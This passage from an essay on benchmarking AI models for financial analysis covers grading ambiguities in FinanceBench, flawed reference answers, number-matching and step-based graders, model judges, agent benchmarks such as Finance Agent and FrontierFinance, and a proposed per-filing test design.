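If a question leaves out the formula, Activision's fixed asset turnover has two defensible answers. Dividing sales by average equipment gives 24.26, which compares a year of sales with roughly the equipment the company had during that year. Using year-end equipment instead gives 25.65 and is simpler because it needs only one balance.

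How far apart the two answers are depends on how much the equipment changed. If it changed by a share g over the year, then

year-end answer / average answer = (2 + g) / (2 + 2g)

Activision's equipment fell from $282 million to $253 million, so g is −0.103 and the answer using year-end equipment is 5.7% higher than the answer using the average. With a 5% tolerance, both definitions get the same grade if equipment grew by less than about 11% or shrank by less than about 9%. A model that always uses the year-end figure would therefore pass for some companies and fail for others, depending on how much their equipment changed.

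FinanceBench gives the formula for Activision but not for every ratio, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reference answers are "valid but still contestable", because the right answer can depend on an analyst's assumptions. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) set stricter rules for its 928 research questions for finance agents. Each question had to state its units, rounding and any assumption that wasn't obvious, and any expert using a legitimate method had to reach the same figure. This makes grading fairer, but it also removes the choice of definition, which is part of an analyst's job.

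### An audit of FinanceBench's files

Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) describes an audit, published in July, of the 150 public FinanceBench questions. The FinanceBench release includes each reference answer twice, once with the questions and once in the files of model results. The audit compared 51 numeric answers and found that 15 differ between the two places, each by a factor of exactly 100. All 15 are percentages, such as one written as 1.9% in one file and 0.019 in the other.

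The Hugging Face copy does give 1.9% as the answer on Activision's capital expenditure, but the 0.019 and the count of 15 come only from the audit. If the count is right, a program that took its reference answers from the results files could reject 15 correct answers, a tenth of the test, and most of them would probably be derived metrics. This doesn't affect the scores that Islam and colleagues published, because people graded those answers.

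The audit also found that the page labels are one too low if the first page counts as page 1. This was true of all 187 evidence pages that Tesseract Academy located in the original PDFs. Islam and colleagues say in the notes released with the data that the count starts from zero, but in their paper they say it starts from one. A tester who followed the paper would give the model the page before the right one and then record its failures as reasoning errors. Kobeissi and Langlais counted from zero.

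Of the 51 numeric answers, 32 appear nowhere in the cited evidence because the questions require calculating them. Their absence is not a fault, and it is consistent with the mix of questions in the Hugging Face copy.

The same copy contains a different kind of fault in its entry for Adobe's 2022 operating margin, where the recorded answer is right but the working is wrong. The working is 6098/16388, which gives 37.2%, but 16,388 is only subscription revenue. Dividing by total revenue of 17,606 gives the recorded answer, 34.6%. Grading a model's steps against the recorded working would therefore penalize a correct calculation.

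### Checking an answer without knowing the right one

Someone using a model on real questions has no reference answer to check against. For these cases, Tesseract Academy built a program that flags an answer if its figure doesn't appear on the page cited as evidence. It tested the program on 1,617 of the answers that Islam and colleagues had labelled by hand. All of these answers attempted a figure, and about 31% were wrong.

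| Where the program looks | Answers flagged | Wrong answers caught | Flagged answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited page | 39.5% | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| The whole filing | 4.1% | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| The cited page, excusing figures that arithmetic can rebuild | 0.6% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

Withholding the answers that the page check flags would raise the accuracy of the answers given from 69% to 78%. Searching the whole filing is much less useful, because a typical filing has 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the cited page, and a wrong figure will usually match one of them by coincidence. The page check may do worse in practice, because the benchmark's annotators supplied the cited pages, while a real system would have to use whatever pages its search returned.

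More than half of the flagged answers were right. Derived metrics explain much of this, because a calculated figure may not appear on the page whether it is correct (24.26) or incorrect (25.65). Tesseract Academy tried excusing any figure that simple arithmetic can produce from the numbers the answer cites, but this excused 629 of the 638 flagged answers, including nearly all the wrong ones.

Accepting any answer that can be calculated from figures on the page doesn't work, because most wrong ratios are correct divisions of the wrong figures, such as 6,489 / 253, which gives the year-end answer. A wrong answer can also match by chance, since even ten numbers give 90 possible divisions, before counting sums, differences or products. Lookup questions don't need this rule, because the correct answer is printed on the page, though a figure from the wrong column will also pass.

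Tesseract Academy goes further and calls the rebuilding test "anti-informative", because excused answers were wrong more often (45.8%) than unexcused ones (22.2%). But there were only nine unexcused answers, two of them wrong, so the data support at most the claim that the test is useless.

A narrower check looked for sums that didn't work out. Answers containing one were wrong 91% of the time, but the check caught only 4% of the wrong answers, about 20 in all. Some models may have miscalculated without showing their working, but visible arithmetic errors were evidently a small part of what went wrong, even in 2023.

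### Any number near any number

Kobeissi and Langlais graded the 50 metrics-generated questions with a program that extracts every number from the model's response and every number from the reference. It accepts the response if any number p from the response is close to any number r from the reference:

|p − r| ≤ 0.03 + 0.03 × |r|

They attribute the tolerance to FinanceBench, but Islam and colleagues allowed only "very small rounding errors" and gave no figure.

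This rule can accept a response that contains no answer. The reference answer for Amazon's revenue growth in 2017 is 30.8%, so any number from about 29.85 to 31.75 matches. Suppose a model replies that it can't find Amazon's revenue for the year ended December 31, 2017. The program marks the reply correct because the 31 in the date falls within that range.

Calculated answers are especially prone to false matches because a model usually writes out its working. A response could calculate 24.26 for Activision, decide that averaging was a mistake and conclude with 25.65, and it would still pass. The fixed 0.03 in the formula can also cause false matches when the reference value is small. For AES's return on assets of −0.02, an answer of 0.01 would pass, even though it indicates a profit instead of a loss.

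The rule would also reject some correct answers, such as 0.019 when the reference is 1.9%, or $8,700 million when the reference is $8.70 billion. Without the responses, nobody can work out whether false matches or false rejections affected Qwen's scores more. The comparison between its scores with different pages is more trustworthy than the scores themselves because the same rule applied to each, but longer responses with more figures still have more chances to match.

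Most of the false matches would disappear if the model had to put its final answer in a marked place and the program compared only that. The program would also need to be given the unit the answer should be in.

### Grading the steps

Another approach is to grade the working as well as the result. In *FinChain*, a program generates each question with a step-by-step solution, and each step has its own result. The grading method, ChainEval, matches the model's steps to the reference steps in order. If the results of two matched steps are within 5% of each other, the pair's score is the similarity of their wording; otherwise it is zero. The steps make up 90% of the final score and the final answer makes up 10%.

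For Activision, the reference steps might be an average of 267.5 and a ratio of 24.26. A model that used net bookings would match both, because its ratio of 23.89 is within 5% of 24.26, while a model that used year-end equipment would match neither. A model that correctly did the whole calculation in one line would match only one of the two steps, so it could score at most about 55%.

Differences in wording lower the ChainEval score further, which probably explains why most of the leading models score between 65% and 67% while giving correct final answers 80% to 85% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the most correct final answers (84.7%), but GPT-5-mini had the highest ChainEval score (67.2%).

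DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct final answer only 29% of the time, which looks like a grading failure because it solved almost 90% of the problems in *FinanceReasoning*. The test capped most responses at 4,096 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it answers. The grading method also takes the last number in a response as the final answer, so a response ending "24.26, using equipment for 2018 and 2019" would count as 2019.

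To validate ChainEval, financial experts scored 100 responses to 20 questions. ChainEval's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the experts' scores for the reasoning, compared with 0.43 for a common measure of word overlap. When the researchers varied the tolerance, the correlation was 0.60 at 1%, 0.64 at 5% and 0.60 at 50%. A 50% tolerance is far too loose for a financial ratio, yet it did as well as 1%, so we can't use this test to decide which tolerance is right.

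Wang and colleagues instead give each question a list of yes-or-no criteria worth different numbers of points. A list for Activision could give points for finding revenue of 6,489, each equipment value, the average and the final 24.26. The year-end answer would earn the points for revenue and one equipment value, and the missing points would show where it differed from the formula. To avoid penalizing other valid methods, the people writing the criteria were told to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 experts would expect it in a perfect answer, but nobody tested whether the steps met that standard.

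Across ten models, these scores averaged 16 points higher than the share of correct final answers. The order of the models mostly stayed the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on final answers and 2.3 points lower on the criteria. Partial credit helps show where models fail, but someone who needs the ratio still needs a correct final answer.

### Models as judges

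Wang and colleagues had two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, grade every response. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether final answers were correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 to 0.97. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) But both judges had the same reference answer and criteria, so they would probably also agree when the reference was wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that the judges' scores are not ground truth.

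Patronus AI, which published FinanceBench, recommends using a model as the judge instead of exact matching because some of the reference answers are long. A model judge is sensible for a question about what drove a change in margins. When the answer is a ratio with a stated formula, unit and number of decimal places, a program can compare it with the reference answer and will give the same result every time.

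People still need to check the judge's verdicts. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) ran some of its models on all the questions, reviewed every answer the judge had marked incorrect, and corrected the human annotation where it was wrong. This finds correct answers that the judge rejected but misses wrong answers that it accepted, so a fair check should sample both rejected and accepted answers.

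Some tests also grade the cited source. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) uses a benchmark called FinRank, where an answer counts only if its content is correct and the model cites at least one of the gold passages. One passage may be enough for a lookup, but for a ratio with figures on two pages, a model could meet the citation requirement without finding the second page.

### Wrong reference answers

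When Tang and colleagues revised four older sets of financial questions for *FinanceReasoning*, they found problems with no solution or more than one reading, incorrect answers, and grading so loose that 0.01, 10 and 1% counted as equivalent. They also had to revise their own drafts of 494 of the 600 questions they kept for *FinMMDocR*, mostly to correct the record of where each number came from, but in 80 cases to correct the program that calculates the answer. In *FinChain*, experts found faults in 29 of the 290 question templates, most often in units, rounding or other details of how numbers were presented. The researchers fixed these faults, but experts had checked most of the templates only once.

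As models improve, any faults left in a test account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Khatuya and colleagues found faulty questions and reference answers among their system's FinQA errors, amounting to roughly 1.7% of the whole test. If a better model failed on only 6% of the same questions, including all the faulty ones, those faults would account for more than a quarter of its apparent errors.

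## How should models be tested on whole analyst tasks?

An analyst with a question about a company usually has to find the right filings, pick out the figures, choose a formula and do the calculation. Since 2025, several groups have tested agents on this whole job. One test question is how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. The expert who answered it opened two annual filings and added three monthly figures from each. The totals were 5,477,608 shares for 2023 and 1,165,827 for 2024, a fall of 79%.

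### Nine kinds of analyst question

The Netflix question comes from a test run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, for which finance experts wrote 537 questions in nine categories.

| Category | Example | Experts' rating | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | Salesforce's revenue for one quarter | Easy | 102 |
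| Qualitative retrieval | Microsoft's products and business model | Easy | 97 |
| Numerical reasoning | The cloud business's share of Amazon's revenue | Easy | 83 |
| Complex retrieval | A drug company's latest capital raise | Medium | 29 |
| Adjustments | An insurer's adjusted profit | Medium | 43 |
| Beat or miss | A company's revenue against its own forecasts | Medium | 69 |
| Trends | The region where Airbnb's revenue grew most | Hard | 33 |
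| Financial modelling | How much Amazon could spend on acquisitions | Hard | 47 |
| Market analysis | Revenue growth at five technology companies | Hard | 34 |

The experts rated simple calculations as easy as lookups. The agents could search the web and the SEC's database of filings, save pages and ask questions about them, but they had no calculator. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average of 46.8% across the nine categories. It took about 3 minutes per question and cost $3.79, compared with 17 minutes and $25.66 for an expert.

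Bigeard and colleagues report that models did better at simple retrieval than at modelling or market analysis, but they published no accuracy figures by category. The overall scores support this finding indirectly. All 22 models scored higher across all questions than they did when the nine category scores were averaged equally (51.4% against 46.8% for o3), so they must have done better in the larger categories, and the three largest are the ones rated easy.

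By May 2026 the best score on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) was 64.4%, and models still did best on simple retrieval. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) replaced the easier categories, added a calculator and share prices to the tools, and does have results by category. These are the best scores in each as of October 29, 2026:

| Category | Best score |
|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% |
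| General qualitative analysis | 83.4% |
| General quantitative analysis | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | 60.5% |
| Comparables (valuing a company against similar ones) | 52.0% |
| Precedents (prices paid in past takeovers) | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% |

The gap between ordinary quantitative questions and modelling is 47 points. But the quantitative category mixes reported figures with calculated ones, such as the difference in inventory days between Home Depot and Lowe's, so these results can't show whether calculating a ratio is harder than looking up a figure.

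The grading also makes long calculations look worse. Each question has a few "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that an answer must include to get any credit, and a financial model has many numbers that depend on one another. When GPT-5.4 Nano had to value a company from its forecast cash flows, it took 34 turns and came close to the expected numbers, but not close enough to get credit for most of them.

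On November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. If this version has as many test questions as the last one (450), each score has a margin of error of up to about 4 points. The top nine models are within 3 points of each other, so their ranking is unreliable.

The questions, tools and grading have all changed since 2025, so the rise from 46.8% to 69.47% doesn't measure progress either. Even the change from version 2 to 2.1 of the test raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 53.5% to 65.4%, while Muse Spark Open's score fell from 61.3% to 60.7% and its rank dropped from third to 28th.

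### Research reports graded by checklist

Investors also ask agents for whole reports. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 220 such requests, ranging from the number of people US Steel employs to a search through every large biotechnology company. Experts wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria, about 52 per request, and a system's score is the average share of these criteria that its answers meet.

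Three models took the test with two sets of tools:

| Model | Web search only | Six tools from Finance Agent v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

Zhang and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that the tools and instructions around a model affect the score more than the model does. Better tools added between 0 and 23 points, while nine models with the same six tools ranged from 30.5% to 49.2%, a spread of about 19 points. The highest score, 56.0%, went to a system from Samaya AI, the company that built the benchmark. Samaya kept about 4,300 similar requests, partly for its own development work, so its system may have had an advantage.

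Scores were lowest on open-ended requests. The best systems met 33% of the criteria when screening for companies and 39% when researching industries and the wider economy. Samaya's system met 80% of the essential criteria on the easiest third of requests and 37% on the hardest third. Zhang and colleagues label 59 requests as numerical reasoning, but they break down the scores by use case and type of criterion, not by this label.

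Much of the credit the agents lost probably has little to do with calculation, because 74% of the criteria are single facts. For example, one request is to identify which medical technology companies will gain or lose under the new US administration in 2025. Its criteria include Becton Dickinson's quarterly sales of $5.27 billion, which the request doesn't mention. An agent loses the same credit for omitting this figure as for getting it wrong.

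### One wrong answer, several possible causes

A final score gives little information about the cause of an error, as a question from Finance Agent v2 shows. The question concerns health insurer Centene's medical loss ratio, the share of premiums it spends on medical care. Insurers whose ratio is below a legal minimum must pay rebates. In 2020 Centene had medical costs of $86,264 million and premium revenue of $100,055 million, so its ratio was 86.2%, above the 85% minimum for many of its plans. Dividing instead by combined premium and service revenue, $103,800 million, gives 83.1%, below that minimum.

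An agent that gives 83.1% as its answer may have read the wrong line, used the wrong definition, or never opened the page where Centene defines the ratio. The final score would be the same in each case.

When a system searches once, a tester can compare the retrieved passages with the answer. This is harder with an agent, because it reads and reasons while it searches. In Bigeard and colleagues' set-up, the agent sends a question about a saved filing to a second call of the same model and sees only the answer. If that second call takes a figure from the wrong column, the right figure never reaches the agent. A tester checking the agent's prompt would then record a retrieval error, even though the model had the page and misread it.

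The agent can also lose evidence after finding it. When a conversation grows too long, the same set-up deletes the oldest messages, which could remove a figure from an early search before the agent uses it in a calculation. Bigeard and colleagues say this was rare and mostly happened when a model kept repeating a failed tool call. An agent that plans to use the wrong formula may also never look for a figure that the right formula needs, as the Activision example showed.

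The stages overlap only partly. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, searches made up at least 80% of tool calls in the first tenth of the work. For Claude Fable 5, calculator calls made up 80% of the last tenth, though GPT-5.6 Sol was still searching the web in the final quarter. A log of every tool call and its result is therefore useful, as long as it includes both the input and the output of the second model call.

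Grading each step helps too, but one early mistake can make many later steps wrong. Wang and colleagues let their judges see the agent's tool calls and calculations, and 63% of the points in their test are for calculation. One question asks how fast the yearly subscription revenue of Udemy, an online course company, would grow if it kept 97% of its current $527.20 million and added $25 million from new customers. The answer is (527.20 × 0.97 + 25) / 527.20 − 1, or 1.74%. An agent that misread the 97% but did everything else correctly would fail five of the nine criteria. Four of those five begin with "Calculates", so simply counting the failures would make a selection error look like an arithmetic error. A grader can avoid this by giving credit for later steps that follow correctly from the wrong number, as school examiners often do.

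### Grading the records as well as the answer

Ghawate's *FinRCA-Bench*, the August 2026 test in which models explain why a payment doesn't match the bank's records, goes further by scoring the retrieved records separately from the answer. This is possible because a program introduced each fault in the 2,250 synthetic cases, so the records that establish the cause are known.

GPT-5.6 Sol, using the search that follows links between records, gets very different scores depending on what counts as success:

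| What counts as success | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model named the right cause | 72.4% |
| The search found every required record | 36.4% |
| The search also met the stricter evidence rules | 18.3% |
| The evidence in the model's answer met those rules | 5.7% |

In 311 of 437 cases, the model named the right cause but gave wrong or incomplete evidence for it. It never invented a record, but on average it cited only 21% of the records on the list. An auditor who has to trace each finding to its records would probably not consider the system nearly ready for use, though someone who read only the first row would.

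The 5.7% in the last row may understate the share of answers that were justified. As Ghawate acknowledges, the lists may demand more than a diagnosis needs, and nobody checked by hand whether the cited records supported the explanations.

The separate scores also show what to repair. The system never identified three of the 15 causes. In 69 of the 71 cases with those causes, the search had failed to find enough evidence, and the other two cases were technical failures. One of the three causes was a bank transaction missing from the company's books. The key evidence for that cause is the absence of a record, which a search can't return. The same problem arises in company accounts when a formula includes an item that a company doesn't have, such as long-term debt. A tester should therefore count a documented check for the item as evidence.

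### Tuning an agent on questions it will not see again

Developers can improve an agent without changing its model, by editing its instructions, memory and search rules. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such improvements carry over to new questions. They used GPT-5.4 as the agent on FinanceBench's 150 public questions, with 366 filings to search. Four automated methods tuned the agent on some of the questions. They then tested each tuned version on 45 others, with five attempts per question.

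The untuned agent got 76.9% of the 45 questions right. The table shows how much each method changed that, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Tuning method | All 45 questions | The 15 metrics-generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | −9.8 (−16.9 to −2.7) | −16.0 (−24.0 to −8.0) |
| HarnessCompass | +0.9 (−4.4 to +6.2) | +1.3 (−2.7 to +5.3) |
| HarnessEvolve | 0.0 (−5.8 to +5.8) | 0.0 (−8.0 to +6.7) |
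| CHASE, the researchers' own method | +1.3 (−4.9 to +7.6) | −4.0 (−9.3 to +1.3) |

Any gains from the methods could have been chance, and Meta-Harness made the agent worse. It had chosen the best of nine versions by their scores on 30 questions. The chosen version scored 84.4%, against 81.1% for the untuned agent. With three attempts per question, that is 76 correct answers out of 90 instead of 73, and the best of nine versions can easily lead by three answers through luck.

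Some apparent gains also depended on how the test presented its search results. One version of the agent did better than the untuned one until the researchers added a note to each search result stating that its boundary was off by ten lines. The filings and the returned text stayed the same, but the note reduced the gain by 10 points on 15 questions kept for checking. New questions alone wouldn't have exposed this weakness, because they would have come in the same format.

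In a separate run on all 150 questions, the untuned agent scored 73%. The agent in *AgenticRAG* scored 92% on the same questions using GPT-5-mini, an older, smaller model. The two studies used different tools and graders, and the *AgenticRAG* agent searched 84 filings instead of 366. We can't tell how much each difference contributed to the 19-point gap, because each study's main result is a single final score.

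### When the final answer is enough

Many users need only that score, because they are choosing an agent and want to know how often it will be right and what it will cost. On Finance Agent v2.1, Inkling 2 Small scores 67.5% at $0.18 per question and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.5% at $4.83. Knowing each model's complete recall would add little to that comparison for most buyers.

A final score is also fairer to agents that find a figure outside the pages a tester has marked or reach the right answer without all the listed evidence, as the model in Ghawate's test often did. It gives developers no reason to make agents return extra pages just to raise recall.

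The score should match what the user needs. The headline scores for Finance Agent v2 include partial credit, and the best model scored 65.4%. When an answer had to pass every check, the best score was lower, though Vals AI reports it as 50.9% in one place and 55.8% in another. Someone who will put the answer straight into a report should look at the stricter score.

Final scores are therefore the right main result to report when comparing finished products, but they are weak evidence of why calculated figures are difficult. Finding the reason requires a test designed for that purpose.

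### A test built around one filing at a time

Such a test could ask the same family of questions about each company. For Activision's 2019 accounts, the family might look like this:

| Question | Figures | Statements | Fiscal years | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 1 | 1 | $6,489 million |
| Net income margin | 2 | 1 | 1 | 23.2% |
| Revenue growth | 2 | 1 | 2 | −13.5% |
| Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8% |
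| Fixed asset turnover | 3 | 2 | 2 | 24.26 |
| Average share of revenue spent on capital expenditure, 2017 to 2019 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.9% |

Each question would state its formula, unit and rounding. Margin and growth both use two figures from one statement, but growth takes them from different years, so a lower score on growth would suggest that models have trouble using a second year. Margin and the capital expenditure share both use two figures from one year, but the share takes them from different statements, so a difference between those scores would suggest that the second statement matters. The test should also ask for each input separately, because capital expenditure may be harder to find than net income.

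The rest of the design follows from the problems in earlier tests:

| Part of the test | What it would reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and derived questions on the same filing | Whether calculated figures are harder for the same company and layout | A program can write the questions, but experts must check the line items |
| Counts of figures, passages and periods | Which of these goes with more errors | Only ratios that fit the pattern are usable |
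| A full run and a gold-evidence run | How many answers improve without the search | Up to twice as many runs, and someone must mark the pages |
| Complete recall, from saved tool results | Whether the agent ever had every figure | A list of all the places where each figure appears |
| Errors by type | Whether to work on reading, formulas or arithmetic | Expert time for each failure |
| Refusals counted apart from wrong answers | How often a user would be misled | Almost nothing |
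| Confidence intervals | Whether a difference could be chance | More companies |
| Filings newer than the model's training data | How much of the score comes from memory | New questions every year, which makes scores harder to compare over time |
| Questions that developers never see | Whether improvements carry over | Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes |

In the gold-evidence run, the agent should keep its calculator and instructions, so that only the search changes. New filings repeat figures from earlier years, so this year's revenue is new to the model, but last year's equipment value may not be. The tester should therefore score new and repeated figures separately. An agent with web access could also find a published copy of the questions and answers.

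The number of companies determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose a model gets the lookup right and the ratio wrong for a share b of companies, and the reverse for a share c. The margin of error on the difference between the two scores is

1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

for n companies. If b is 15% and c is 5%, the lookup score is 10 points higher. With 50 companies the margin is 12 points, so the difference could be chance. With 300 companies it is 5 points.

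Asking six questions about each of 300 companies, once in a full run and once in a gold-evidence run, would take 3,600 runs. At the prices on Finance Agent v2.1, that would cost about $17,400 with Claude Fable 5.2 or about $650 with Inkling 2 Small. These are probably overestimates, because the questions are simpler than those in Finance Agent and the gold-evidence runs involve no searching. Asking for the remaining inputs separately would add to the cost. If diagnosing a failure takes an expert as long as answering a question did in the 2025 study, sorting 100 failures by type would cost about $2,600, or twice that with a second expert to check the labels.

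A tester who can't run the full test should keep the 300 companies and cut the family to revenue, margin and fixed asset turnover, which halves the number of runs. Even the smallest test should save the tool results and count refusals separately, since both take little effort.
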